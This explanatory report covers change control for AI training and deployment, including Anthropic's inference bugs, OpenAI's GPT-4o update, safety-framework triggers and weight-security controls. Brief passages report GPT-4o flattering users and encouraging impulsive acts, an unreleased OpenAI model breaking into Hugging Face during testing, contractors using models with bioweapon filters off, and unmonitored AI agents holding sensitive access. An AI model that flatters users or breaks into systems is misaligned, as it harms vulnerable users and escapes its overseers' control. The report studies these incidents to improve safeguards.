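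Waiting for that relaunch may have been expensive. If the first 18.5 days had gone as well as the rest, the run would have finished almost four days earlier, saving about $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This is an upper estimate because the team didn't have all the fixes on the first day and the cluster spent some of the time on other work. The last part also lasted only 3.4 days, so luck with hardware may explain why it went well.

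Freezes also keep known bugs in place. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a software package that crashed from time to time. A newer release fixed the problem, but the model's developers couldn't switch immediately because their code depended on an older version of another program. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that training hardware needs frequent firmware updates and urgent security patches because it is so new.

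*No Second Run* reports that much of the experimenting took place before the main run. The team trained two pilots, stopping them after one trillion and three trillion tokens, and then trained the final model on 11.8 trillion. After one trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the final model. The team changed its data and its settings as well as fixing bugs, so the gain doesn't show how much the bug fixes contributed.

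### Choosing a method for each kind of change

No published study seems to have compared these methods on similar runs. ByteDance's runs spent more time on useful work than Reflection's, but the hardware, the definitions and the teams' experience all differed. The table is therefore a judgment based on how each kind of change can fail.

| Change | Freeze for the whole run | Scheduled windows | Continuous small updates |
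|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Leaves known bugs and security holes | Best if every machine must change together | Best if old and new versions can work together |
| Network settings | Reasonable for settings the run relies on | Best for shared equipment | Suitable for single machines |
| Training code | Simplifies diagnosis but gives up speed | Best for changes that alter the results | Best for speed improvements that pass a replay |
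| Data | Prevents repair of bad data | Best, with a checkpoint saved first | Makes it hard to tell which change had which effect |

Network settings deserve caution because they can break the tools engineers need for repairs. Gupta and colleagues describe a configuration change that allowed larger network messages across Meta's fleet. Because of a firmware bug, a new network card couldn't handle these messages while a server was starting up, and about 3% of the servers with this card failed to boot. Installing a fix normally required the same boot process. Engineers took three weeks to find the cause and six to recover. These were ordinary servers, but a training run that needs every machine would have been more vulnerable.

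Changes to training data are the hardest to judge. Meta adjusted the data mix several times while it trained Llama 3, adding more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reducing sources that had turned out to be poor. A total freeze would have ruled out these improvements. But a new mix may take days to show its effects, so engineers who change the data every day would struggle to work out which change had helped. A better test score can also mislead. *No Second Run* warns that adding certain examples too early can raise a model's scores now while leaving less room for improvement later in training.

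### Changes that need the owner's approval

Reflection gave each launch a named owner, called a "rev captain", who tracked the proposed changes, coordinated the tests and started the job. Unlike an external approver, this owner belongs to the project and knows the state of the run. One company's practice is weak evidence, but the cost figures suggest that an owner should decide on changes that could ruin days of work too expensive to repeat, because an hour's delay is minor by comparison.

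The owner of a frontier run should approve at least these changes:

- Starting the full run, or restarting it from the beginning.
- Changing the data mix, the learning rate, the numerical precision or how the model is split across GPUs.
- Installing any code that alters the results of a replay.
- Changing network or storage settings that the whole run shares.
- Going back to a checkpoint more than a few hours old, or deleting the old checkpoints.
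- Turning off or loosening a check for corruption.

The owner doesn't need to approve replacing a failed machine, updating firmware on a few servers that then pass their tests, or installing faster code that gives identical results. These changes are frequent and easy to undo, and the owner would probably approve them without careful review.

The owner will often need help from several teams. In the pilots for *No Second Run*, two layers of the model were distributing their work very unevenly, although the average across all layers looked normal. The problem appeared in the training measurements, but its cause was an infrastructure change that interacted with the optimizer, the software that adjusts the model's weights. *No Second Run* concludes that no team could have solved the problem alone. AI agents helped by searching records of code changes, settings and test results that were too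 long for anyone to read in full.

The owner also has to be easy to reach. If the run has stopped, each hour of waiting costs $33,000, which is more than many of the mistakes that approval is meant to prevent would cost. Reflection had two people on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts, with a shared log of every failure and fix. An owner could let on-call staff approve urgent repairs within agreed limits.

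If the replay shows that the new driver gives the same results and works alongside the old one, the owner can roll it out through rolling maintenance, with the upgrade controller set to wait for the run's next planned stop or to use only spare machines. If the new driver changes the results, even slightly, the owner should decide whether the upgrade is worth making before the run ends, and should save a checkpoint before upgrading.

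## Changes that alter how a deployed model behaves

Training ends with a fixed set of weights, but the model's answers can still get better or worse afterwards, because they also depend on the software around the weights. Several parts of that software can change a model's behaviour:

- Inference code runs the weights on a request and picks each token of the answer.
- A compiler translates that code into instructions for a particular chip, and may alter how the chip does the arithmetic.
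- Routing determines which server handles a request.
- Default settings apply when a user hasn't chosen anything else. One of them is how long the model reasons before it answers.
- A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's conversation.
- Context handling determines which parts of a long conversation the model still receives.

A mistake in any of these can cause a silent regression, which the health checks in an ordinary canary release would probably miss. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, after investigating two periods when users complained that Claude had got worse.

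### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began complaining about Claude's responses in early August 2025. The complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. It then found three separate bugs.

Starting on August 5, one bug misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with up to a million tokens of context. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

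These percentages don't show how unevenly the bug affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while other users saw nothing unusual. The bug rarely affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. On Amazon's, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

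Another bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The inference code occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the configuration back on September 2.

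The last bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the inference code picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. The compiler was running some operations in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

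In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations when the chip processed certain numbers of requests together. The fault came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

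Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on September 4. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

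A reviewer would have had trouble objecting to that August change, since removing a workaround after fixing its cause is normally good practice. The load-balancing change would have looked even safer. It became harmful only because of a routing bug that was already three weeks old.

Anthropic had also run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may read the error message, fix the code and still pass the test, even though a user would have noticed the error. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints spiked on August 29, but engineers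 didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's load-balancing change.

Afterwards, the company developed evaluations that better distinguished working versions from broken ones. It said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. That check targets a symptom engineers had already seen, so it would probably do little against a new kind of bug. The production tests are more general and are the only one of these measures well suited to the routing bug.

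### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints increased again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. This time the inference service worked properly, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the recently released Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, the company reversed the decision.

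Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately, and its internal tests had apparently measured it correctly, but the company misjudged how much speed users would give up for better answers. More testing of the model would not have shown this, though a trial with a small share of customers might have. Most people never change a default, so the choice of default determines the setting for nearly everyone.

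On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles sessions idle for more than an hour. When a user resumes such a session, the servers must process the conversation again because their temporary copy has expired. To reduce that work, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing their temporary copies, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

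This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on April 16 Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls (its requests to run other programs) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus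 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The company then tightened its controls. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues the ablations. It also has tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit, which should help expose unauthorized edits. More employees will use exactly the version that customers get. Any change that could make the model less capable in exchange for something else will have a soak period (extra time in limited use), more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

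These measures are sensible, but the last one depends on someone recognizing the trade-off beforehand. The March 26 change was meant to save work without affecting the answers. An engineer who believed that might have considered it harmless and skipped the soak period.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, even though some of its staff had noticed that something was wrong. The update included new training as well as product changes, and it made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

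OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. The update combined several changes that each looked good alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

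Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check", and a small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

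The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was the fastest repair, so a company that strictly controls its prompts still needs a quick way to change them in an emergency.

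The original system message may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects".

OpenAI changed its launch process in several ways:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good.
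- Sycophancy evaluations are part of the process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers' vibe checks. That is fair in hindsight, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then an update that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance of being bad. Holding it back for more tests is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than about 4.4 times as much harm as the delay, assuming the extra tests would find the problem. A bad launch probably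 would do that much harm if many people consult the model about their health and relationships.

One compromise could be to copy the Navy's rule for flight decks, so that a launch pauses automatically when a tester raises a doubt and resumes only after someone has looked for the cause. The tester would not have a permanent veto. People with the relevant knowledge were already part of OpenAI's process, so approval by more distant managers would have added little.

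### How many tests a small regression needs

Anthropic blamed its slow detection in 2025 partly on relying too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Some arithmetic shows how serious the noise can be.

Suppose the old version of a service passes 60% of the questions in a test. Engineers run the test on both versions and ask whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates, the number of trials needed for each version (each "arm" of the test) is approximately

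n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test wrongly reports a difference one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.485 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 trials per arm.

| Fault | Pass rate falls from 60% to | Trials per arm |
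|---|---|---|
| 16% of requests fail outright | 50.4% | 420 |
| The model is slightly worse overall | 57% | 4,200 |
| 0.8% of requests fail outright | 59.52% | 164,000 |
| 0.8% of requests are ten points less likely to pass | 59.92% | 5.9 million |

Detecting a fault half as large takes four times as many trials. A test with 500 questions per arm can reliably detect only a drop of about nine points or more. If each trial is a coding task that costs a dollar, finding the three-point drop costs $8,400 for both arms, and finding the fault in 0.8% of requests costs $328,000. Few companies would pay that for each routine change to their routing.

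Testing many changes also produces false alarms. With 50 releases a day and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three apparent differences daily. Tightening the level to 0.1% would cut this to about one every 20 days, but detecting the three-point drop would then take 9,200 trials per arm.

A canary on a busy service easily handles 164,000 requests, but nobody knows which of the answers were wrong. Test questions have known answers, but they are expensive to run in large numbers. Web server crashes are easier to count, and they normally affect so few requests that even a small increase can stand out. A small increase in errors is harder to notice in a model that fails 40% of difficult questions even when it is working normally.

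Some symptoms are much easier to find than the table suggests. Healthy software almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer. If a bug does so in one answer out of 1,000, a program that scans 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This kind of search works only if someone has thought of the symptom in advance.

### Soak periods, paired tests and tests in production

A soak period works like the bake time in Meta's pipelines but can last days or weeks, so user feedback accumulates. Suppose a canary gives 100,000 answers a day, users rate 1% of them, and 60% of the ratings are normally positive. Detecting a fall to 57% takes 4,200 ratings, which would take a little over four days to collect, while a one-hour canary would collect about 42.

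The session bug in Claude Code appeared only after a user left for an hour and came back, so a half-hour trial would never have triggered it. But longer tests can also miss problems. Anthropic tested the shorter system prompt internally for weeks without noticing the damage, because its evaluations didn't measure what got worse. A longer A/B test of GPT-4o might not have helped, since it would have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery.

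Paired tests reduce the noise by giving both versions the same questions and counting only those where the results differ. Suppose the old version always passes 60% of the questions and always fails the rest. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests would then turn about five passes into failures in every 1,000 questions, and no failures into passes. Six such failures would be statistically significant, and about 1,650 questions would give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. An unpaired test would need 164,000 questions per arm for the same chance of detecting the fault.

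Real models choose tokens partly at random, so the same version may pass a question once and fail it the next time. If a fifth of the questions give different results on the two versions, almost entirely by chance, a paired test needs about 1,700 questions to detect the three-point drop and 68,000 to detect the effect of the 0.8% fault. Pairing still reduces the number of questions needed, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

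Engineers can avoid most of this randomness by giving both versions the same text and comparing the probabilities for the next token, before the inference code picks one. The probabilities won't match exactly if the chips round numbers differently, so the test has to allow some difference, as the replays that check training code do. To catch the top-token bug, engineers would also have to check which tokens the code kept as candidates, and run the test with many different numbers of simultaneous requests.

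Comparing a model's output probabilities before and after a change is probably the best pre-release test for a driver upgrade on an inference service, because a new driver shouldn't noticeably alter them. The comparison is less useful for a new system prompt, which is supposed to change the answers, so engineers have to judge whether the new answers are better.

None of these tests would have caught the routing bug if engineers had run them on test servers with correct routing. Continuous evaluation in production sends test questions through the same routers, settings and servers that customers use. If 16% of requests failed outright, a company that sent 100 questions an hour and compared the results with an equally large earlier sample would need about four hours to detect the fault. If only 0.8% failed, it would need more than two months.

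The routing bug began by affecting 0.8% of requests and grew to 16% after a change to a different system, which a check before release couldn't have predicted. Tests in production could have limited the worst phase to hours, but that estimate is optimistic because misrouted requests often produced worse answers, which are harder to detect than complete failures. The tests should also include long conversations, because a single question can't reveal a fault that keeps affecting the same user across messages, or one that appears only after an hour's break.

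User reports are still useful for finding faults that tests don't cover. In both of Anthropic's investigations, users reported problems before the company detected them itself, and Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users helped it isolate the bugs.

### When an update should trigger a new safety evaluation

The tests described so far measure whether a model has become worse at its job. Before releasing a new frontier model, companies also test whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by building a biological weapon. They can't repeat weeks of such testing for every prompt edit, so their safety frameworks specify when a new assessment is needed.

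Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed for risk. If it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

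Longer intervals between evaluations can improve their quality. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval from three months to six so that its teams wouldn't rush (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include major new features, letting customers retrain a model, and small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If a model fell below the dangerous level, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing it ordinarily need no further safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

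The condition about unexpected increases is partly circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update is more capable than expected until it has tested the update. OpenAI could solve this by running a quick automated test on every update and saving the more demanding tests for updates that score unexpectedly well.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, similarly calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

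European rules cover more than changes in capability. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI intends to follow the code. The company will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Further training could undermine that case, as could a serious incident or a new way of using the model that increases the risk. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

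OpenAI's framework also provides for lighter evaluations when the company releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These are close to the automated test, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, so it could release an update without one and still follow its framework.

OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon. In August 2026, the company said that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted its newest systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, before any check tied to a public release would have applied. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first model to reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards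 safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would move the trigger for safety checks from release to training.

Most of the changes in this section would not have triggered a new assessment under any of these frameworks. Anthropic's bugs made Claude less capable, and its default setting stayed within a range the company already offered. GPT-4o's sycophancy could harm vulnerable people, but it wasn't one of the capabilities the Preparedness Framework tracks. These limits are reasonable for rules about catastrophes, but they mean companies need a separate process for everyday behaviour. OpenAI recognized this when it let behavioural problems block a launch.

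The emphasis on capability leaves a gap, because a change that weakens a model's refusals or the filters around it can make the model more dangerous without making it more capable. For example, a shorter system prompt might omit a warning, or a routing error might let requests bypass a monitor. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep to the protections described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, but it can generally wait to report these until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. The condition in OpenAI's governance framework could cover a weakened filter, but only if someone notices the weakness.

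A small automated test could help a company notice when a change alters its model's behavior. If a model normally refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests, about 2,300 trials of each version can detect a fall to 98%, which would double the number of harmful answers. Refusal tests are usually short, so a company could run them after every change to a prompt, a router or the inference code.

Companies can also reduce the need for new tests by testing broadly at the start. The Preparedness Framework calls for evaluating a model at its most capable settings, so a later change to the default reasoning effort stays within the range already tested. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also published results for different levels of effort instead of a single score. Adding new tools or raising the maximum effort beyond what the tests covered would still justify another evaluation.

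Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 2% better at some dangerous task, none may look significant, but together they make it 22% better. A company should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated, not with the previous release. Under its policy, Anthropic compares models with ones whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Outsiders would find such comparisons hard to check, because a model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that it continually revises its models, so the scores it gives for an older model may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

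## Changes that could weaken security or safeguards

Tests and staged rollouts are good at catching accidental faults but much less useful against someone who wants to disable a filter or copy a model's weights. That person can choose a change that passes every test and make it when few colleagues are watching.

A dishonest employee may not have started out that way. The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes how outsiders recruit employees. A recruiter can pretend to be anyone, such as a campaigner who shares an employee's view that AI is advancing too fast. Another might ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report it unless the employee does more. An attacker can also get in without the employee's help by stealing a password or taking over a laptop.

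### Why a clean record proves little

The absence of a known theft doesn't show that a lab's controls are unnecessary. Even if the chance of a theft were 45% a year, the lab would have a 5% chance of going five years without one. The lab could also miss a theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has already leaked with no way to get it back.

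The break-even rule for approval steps still applies when the probability is tiny and the loss is huge. Suppose employees make 50 sensitive requests each working day, and a second person spends ten minutes reviewing each at $100 an hour. That costs about $208,000 a year. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage, the review is worth paying for if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by at least 0.02 percentage points, or about one in 4,800. No incident record could reveal such a small difference, so a lab has to judge the review by examining how it works and trying to break it.

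### Two-person authorization, step by step

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a rule for access to model weights. The company activated these protections, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. With logging included, the process has five steps:

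1. An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason.
2. A second person authorizes the request at the time the employee makes it.
3. The system grants access only after the second person agrees.
4. The system logs the request, the approval and the access.
5. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

The physical key prevents an intruder from getting in with a stolen password alone. Approval at the time of the request lets the second person ask whether the colleague really made it. The log helps investigators, and RAND recommends keeping it where staff can add entries but not edit them. Expiry removes forgotten permissions from old projects, which an intruder could otherwise use.

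Two-person authorization differs from a change board mainly in being technically enforced. An engineer with the right password can make a change without the board's approval, though the board's records may still satisfy an auditor who asks about segregation of duties. RAND insists that staff must have no way around the second approval for sensitive code, whether by forcing a change through or by editing the files directly. Two-person authorization can also be much faster than a board, since one colleague can answer within minutes.

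The benefit depends on how many people have access. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of being dishonest, coerced or hacked, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

The middle column gives the risk if one person can act alone. If an action takes two people, the last column is a closer estimate but still too high, because both would have to be compromised at the same time and work for the same attacker. However, one attacker might target the whole team, and then the compromises wouldn't be independent.

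### What RAND recommends

The limits on the number of people in the table are RAND's suggestions for a lab that wants to stop criminal gangs and its own employees from stealing model weights. RAND calls this Security Level 3, the middle of five levels. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights with a strict limit on output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could copy them. Each new full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

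RAND also recommends that two people approve every update to sensitive code, that nobody have permanent access, and that security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. It recommends using software to enforce these policies wherever possible. As an example of what happens without such enforcement, it cites the millions of emails that people meant to send to US military addresses, which end in .mil, but sent to Mali's .ml domain instead.

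Level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, adds a wait of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. The wait gives honest employees time to notice the change, if some of them look at proposed changes.

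If a stopped training run on 16,384 GPUs needed a change to the code that controls access before it could resume, a 24-hour wait would cost about $786,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A lab should therefore keep that code small and separate from the code that engineers change to repair a run.

Some of RAND's recommendations would have labs make changes faster. A Level 1 lab normally has two weeks to install software updates on company devices. A Level 3 lab has two days to install critical security updates on employees' devices and seven days on production systems. If the new driver on a training cluster fixes a critical security hole, a lab that waits for a monthly board meeting to approve it would miss the deadline.

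RAND also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a control that works even if two employees conspire. At its example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind. A limit doesn't protect the weights if someone can raise it, so changing it should itself require two people.

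All of this is expert judgment, and RAND didn't measure how many thefts each control prevents. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought a lab couldn't protect its weights unless it limited access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limits on output could work without seriously obstructing legitimate research. A later RAND publication extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI models, which is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

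### Checking that the approved code is the code that runs

After two people approve a harmless change, a third can replace it before it reaches production. Reviewers read source code, which a build system usually turns into the program that machines run, and an attacker can interfere during or after that build.

Provenance is a record of which source code went into a program and how the build system made it. A digital signature on the record shows whether anyone has altered it. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines, defines levels of protection for builds and for source code. The table lists the levels most relevant to sabotage, with example attacks from SLSA.

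| Level | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1: a record of the build exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version | None, since an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Build 2: a hosted build service signs the record | Tampering after the build | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file |
| Build 3: the build service resists tampering | Tampering during the build | SolarWinds: an intruder's implant added malicious code to each build |
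| Source 4: two people review every change | A malicious change by one person | SushiSwap: a contractor redirected cryptocurrency to themselves |

SLSA (2025) added source levels in November 2025. They partly address RAND's criticism from the year before that SLSA covered how a program was built but not whether someone had tampered with the source. The lower levels require version control, a reliable history and technical enforcement of an organization's own rules.

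SLSA's *Source* requires agreement from two "trusted persons", whom it defines as humans, so even at a company where AI writes most of the code, an engineer can't count a model as the second person. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no individual can control its identity or code. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions probably shouldn't qualify.

The two people must also approve the final version, including any edits made during the review. Otherwise an attacker could get approval for a harmless change and then add a malicious line. Anthropic uses Claude to help with repeat reviews when someone makes a minor update to an approved change. This saves time, but an attacker would want a malicious update to look minor, so a person should still check updates to security code.

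Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, describes how the company enforces such rules at large scale. Borg is the system that runs Google's services. When someone asks it to start a program, an automatic check looks for evidence that the code came from the official source and a trusted build. Settings must go through the same review as code. If anything is missing, Borg does not start the program, even if the engineer normally has permission to deploy it. At least once a day, another check looks for running programs that no longer meet the rules and alerts their owners.

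Google reports that these checks made changes simpler to manage and its systems more reliable, but it sells a version of the technology and gives no figures. It also makes an exception for machine-learning work, because human review before deployment doesn't suit rapid trial and error. Google uses other controls there but doesn't describe them.

For the driver upgrade, the cluster's managers could require two people to approve the new version number and have every machine reject any driver without a valid signature from the supplier. This is worth doing because a driver has deep access to a machine, and a malicious one might be able to read the weights. But a signature doesn't prove that the supplier's code is safe. The build standard SLSA doesn't assess code quality, and a program's SLSA level doesn't cover the other software it depends on. RAND recommends SLSA Level 4 but calls it "far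 from a guarantee".

### Anthropic's rules and their limits

Besides controlling access to the weights, Anthropic tightened its rules for code that handles weights and security. Some changes need extra reviews, named teams own the most sensitive files, and every change carries a cryptographic signature that identifies its author. The company said these measures didn't significantly slow its engineers. It published no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the extra reviews applied only to some changes. The full program had more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles.

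Earlier that month, Anthropic had amended its policy so that ASL-3 protections no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes everyone who could use the two-person system. The system probably makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't promise that it was enough to stop them.

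Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its security must now protect against insider threats, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and it names RAND's Level 4. This recommendation goes further than Anthropic's commitments for itself, but it addresses a real weakness of two-person rules, which is that an approval isn't independent if the requester can dismiss the approver.

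Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed problems that control over the weights couldn't have prevented. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters that block biological content. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of the problem, after an outside tip, and nobody took any weights.

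*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also lists an instance from the Risk Report of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A lab should therefore treat turning off a filter or monitor as a sensitive action in its own right, with two approvers and an expiry date. A contractor project that needs unfiltered answers could still get them, but someone would have to renew the exemption and would notice if it was broader than necessary.

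### Grok's two failures in 2025

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its Grok chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI didn't name the person or explain how the edit got through.

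If that account is right, technically enforced two-person authorization would have stopped the edit. xAI already had a review rule, but its production system evidently accepted a prompt that hadn't passed review. A check like Google's would have kept that prompt from loading. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, so the company had prior warning.

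The company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts on GitHub, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Requiring review addresses the cause. Publishing the prompts does less for security, because outsiders can't tell whether Grok is using the published version. Signed provenance could link the published prompt to the one in use.

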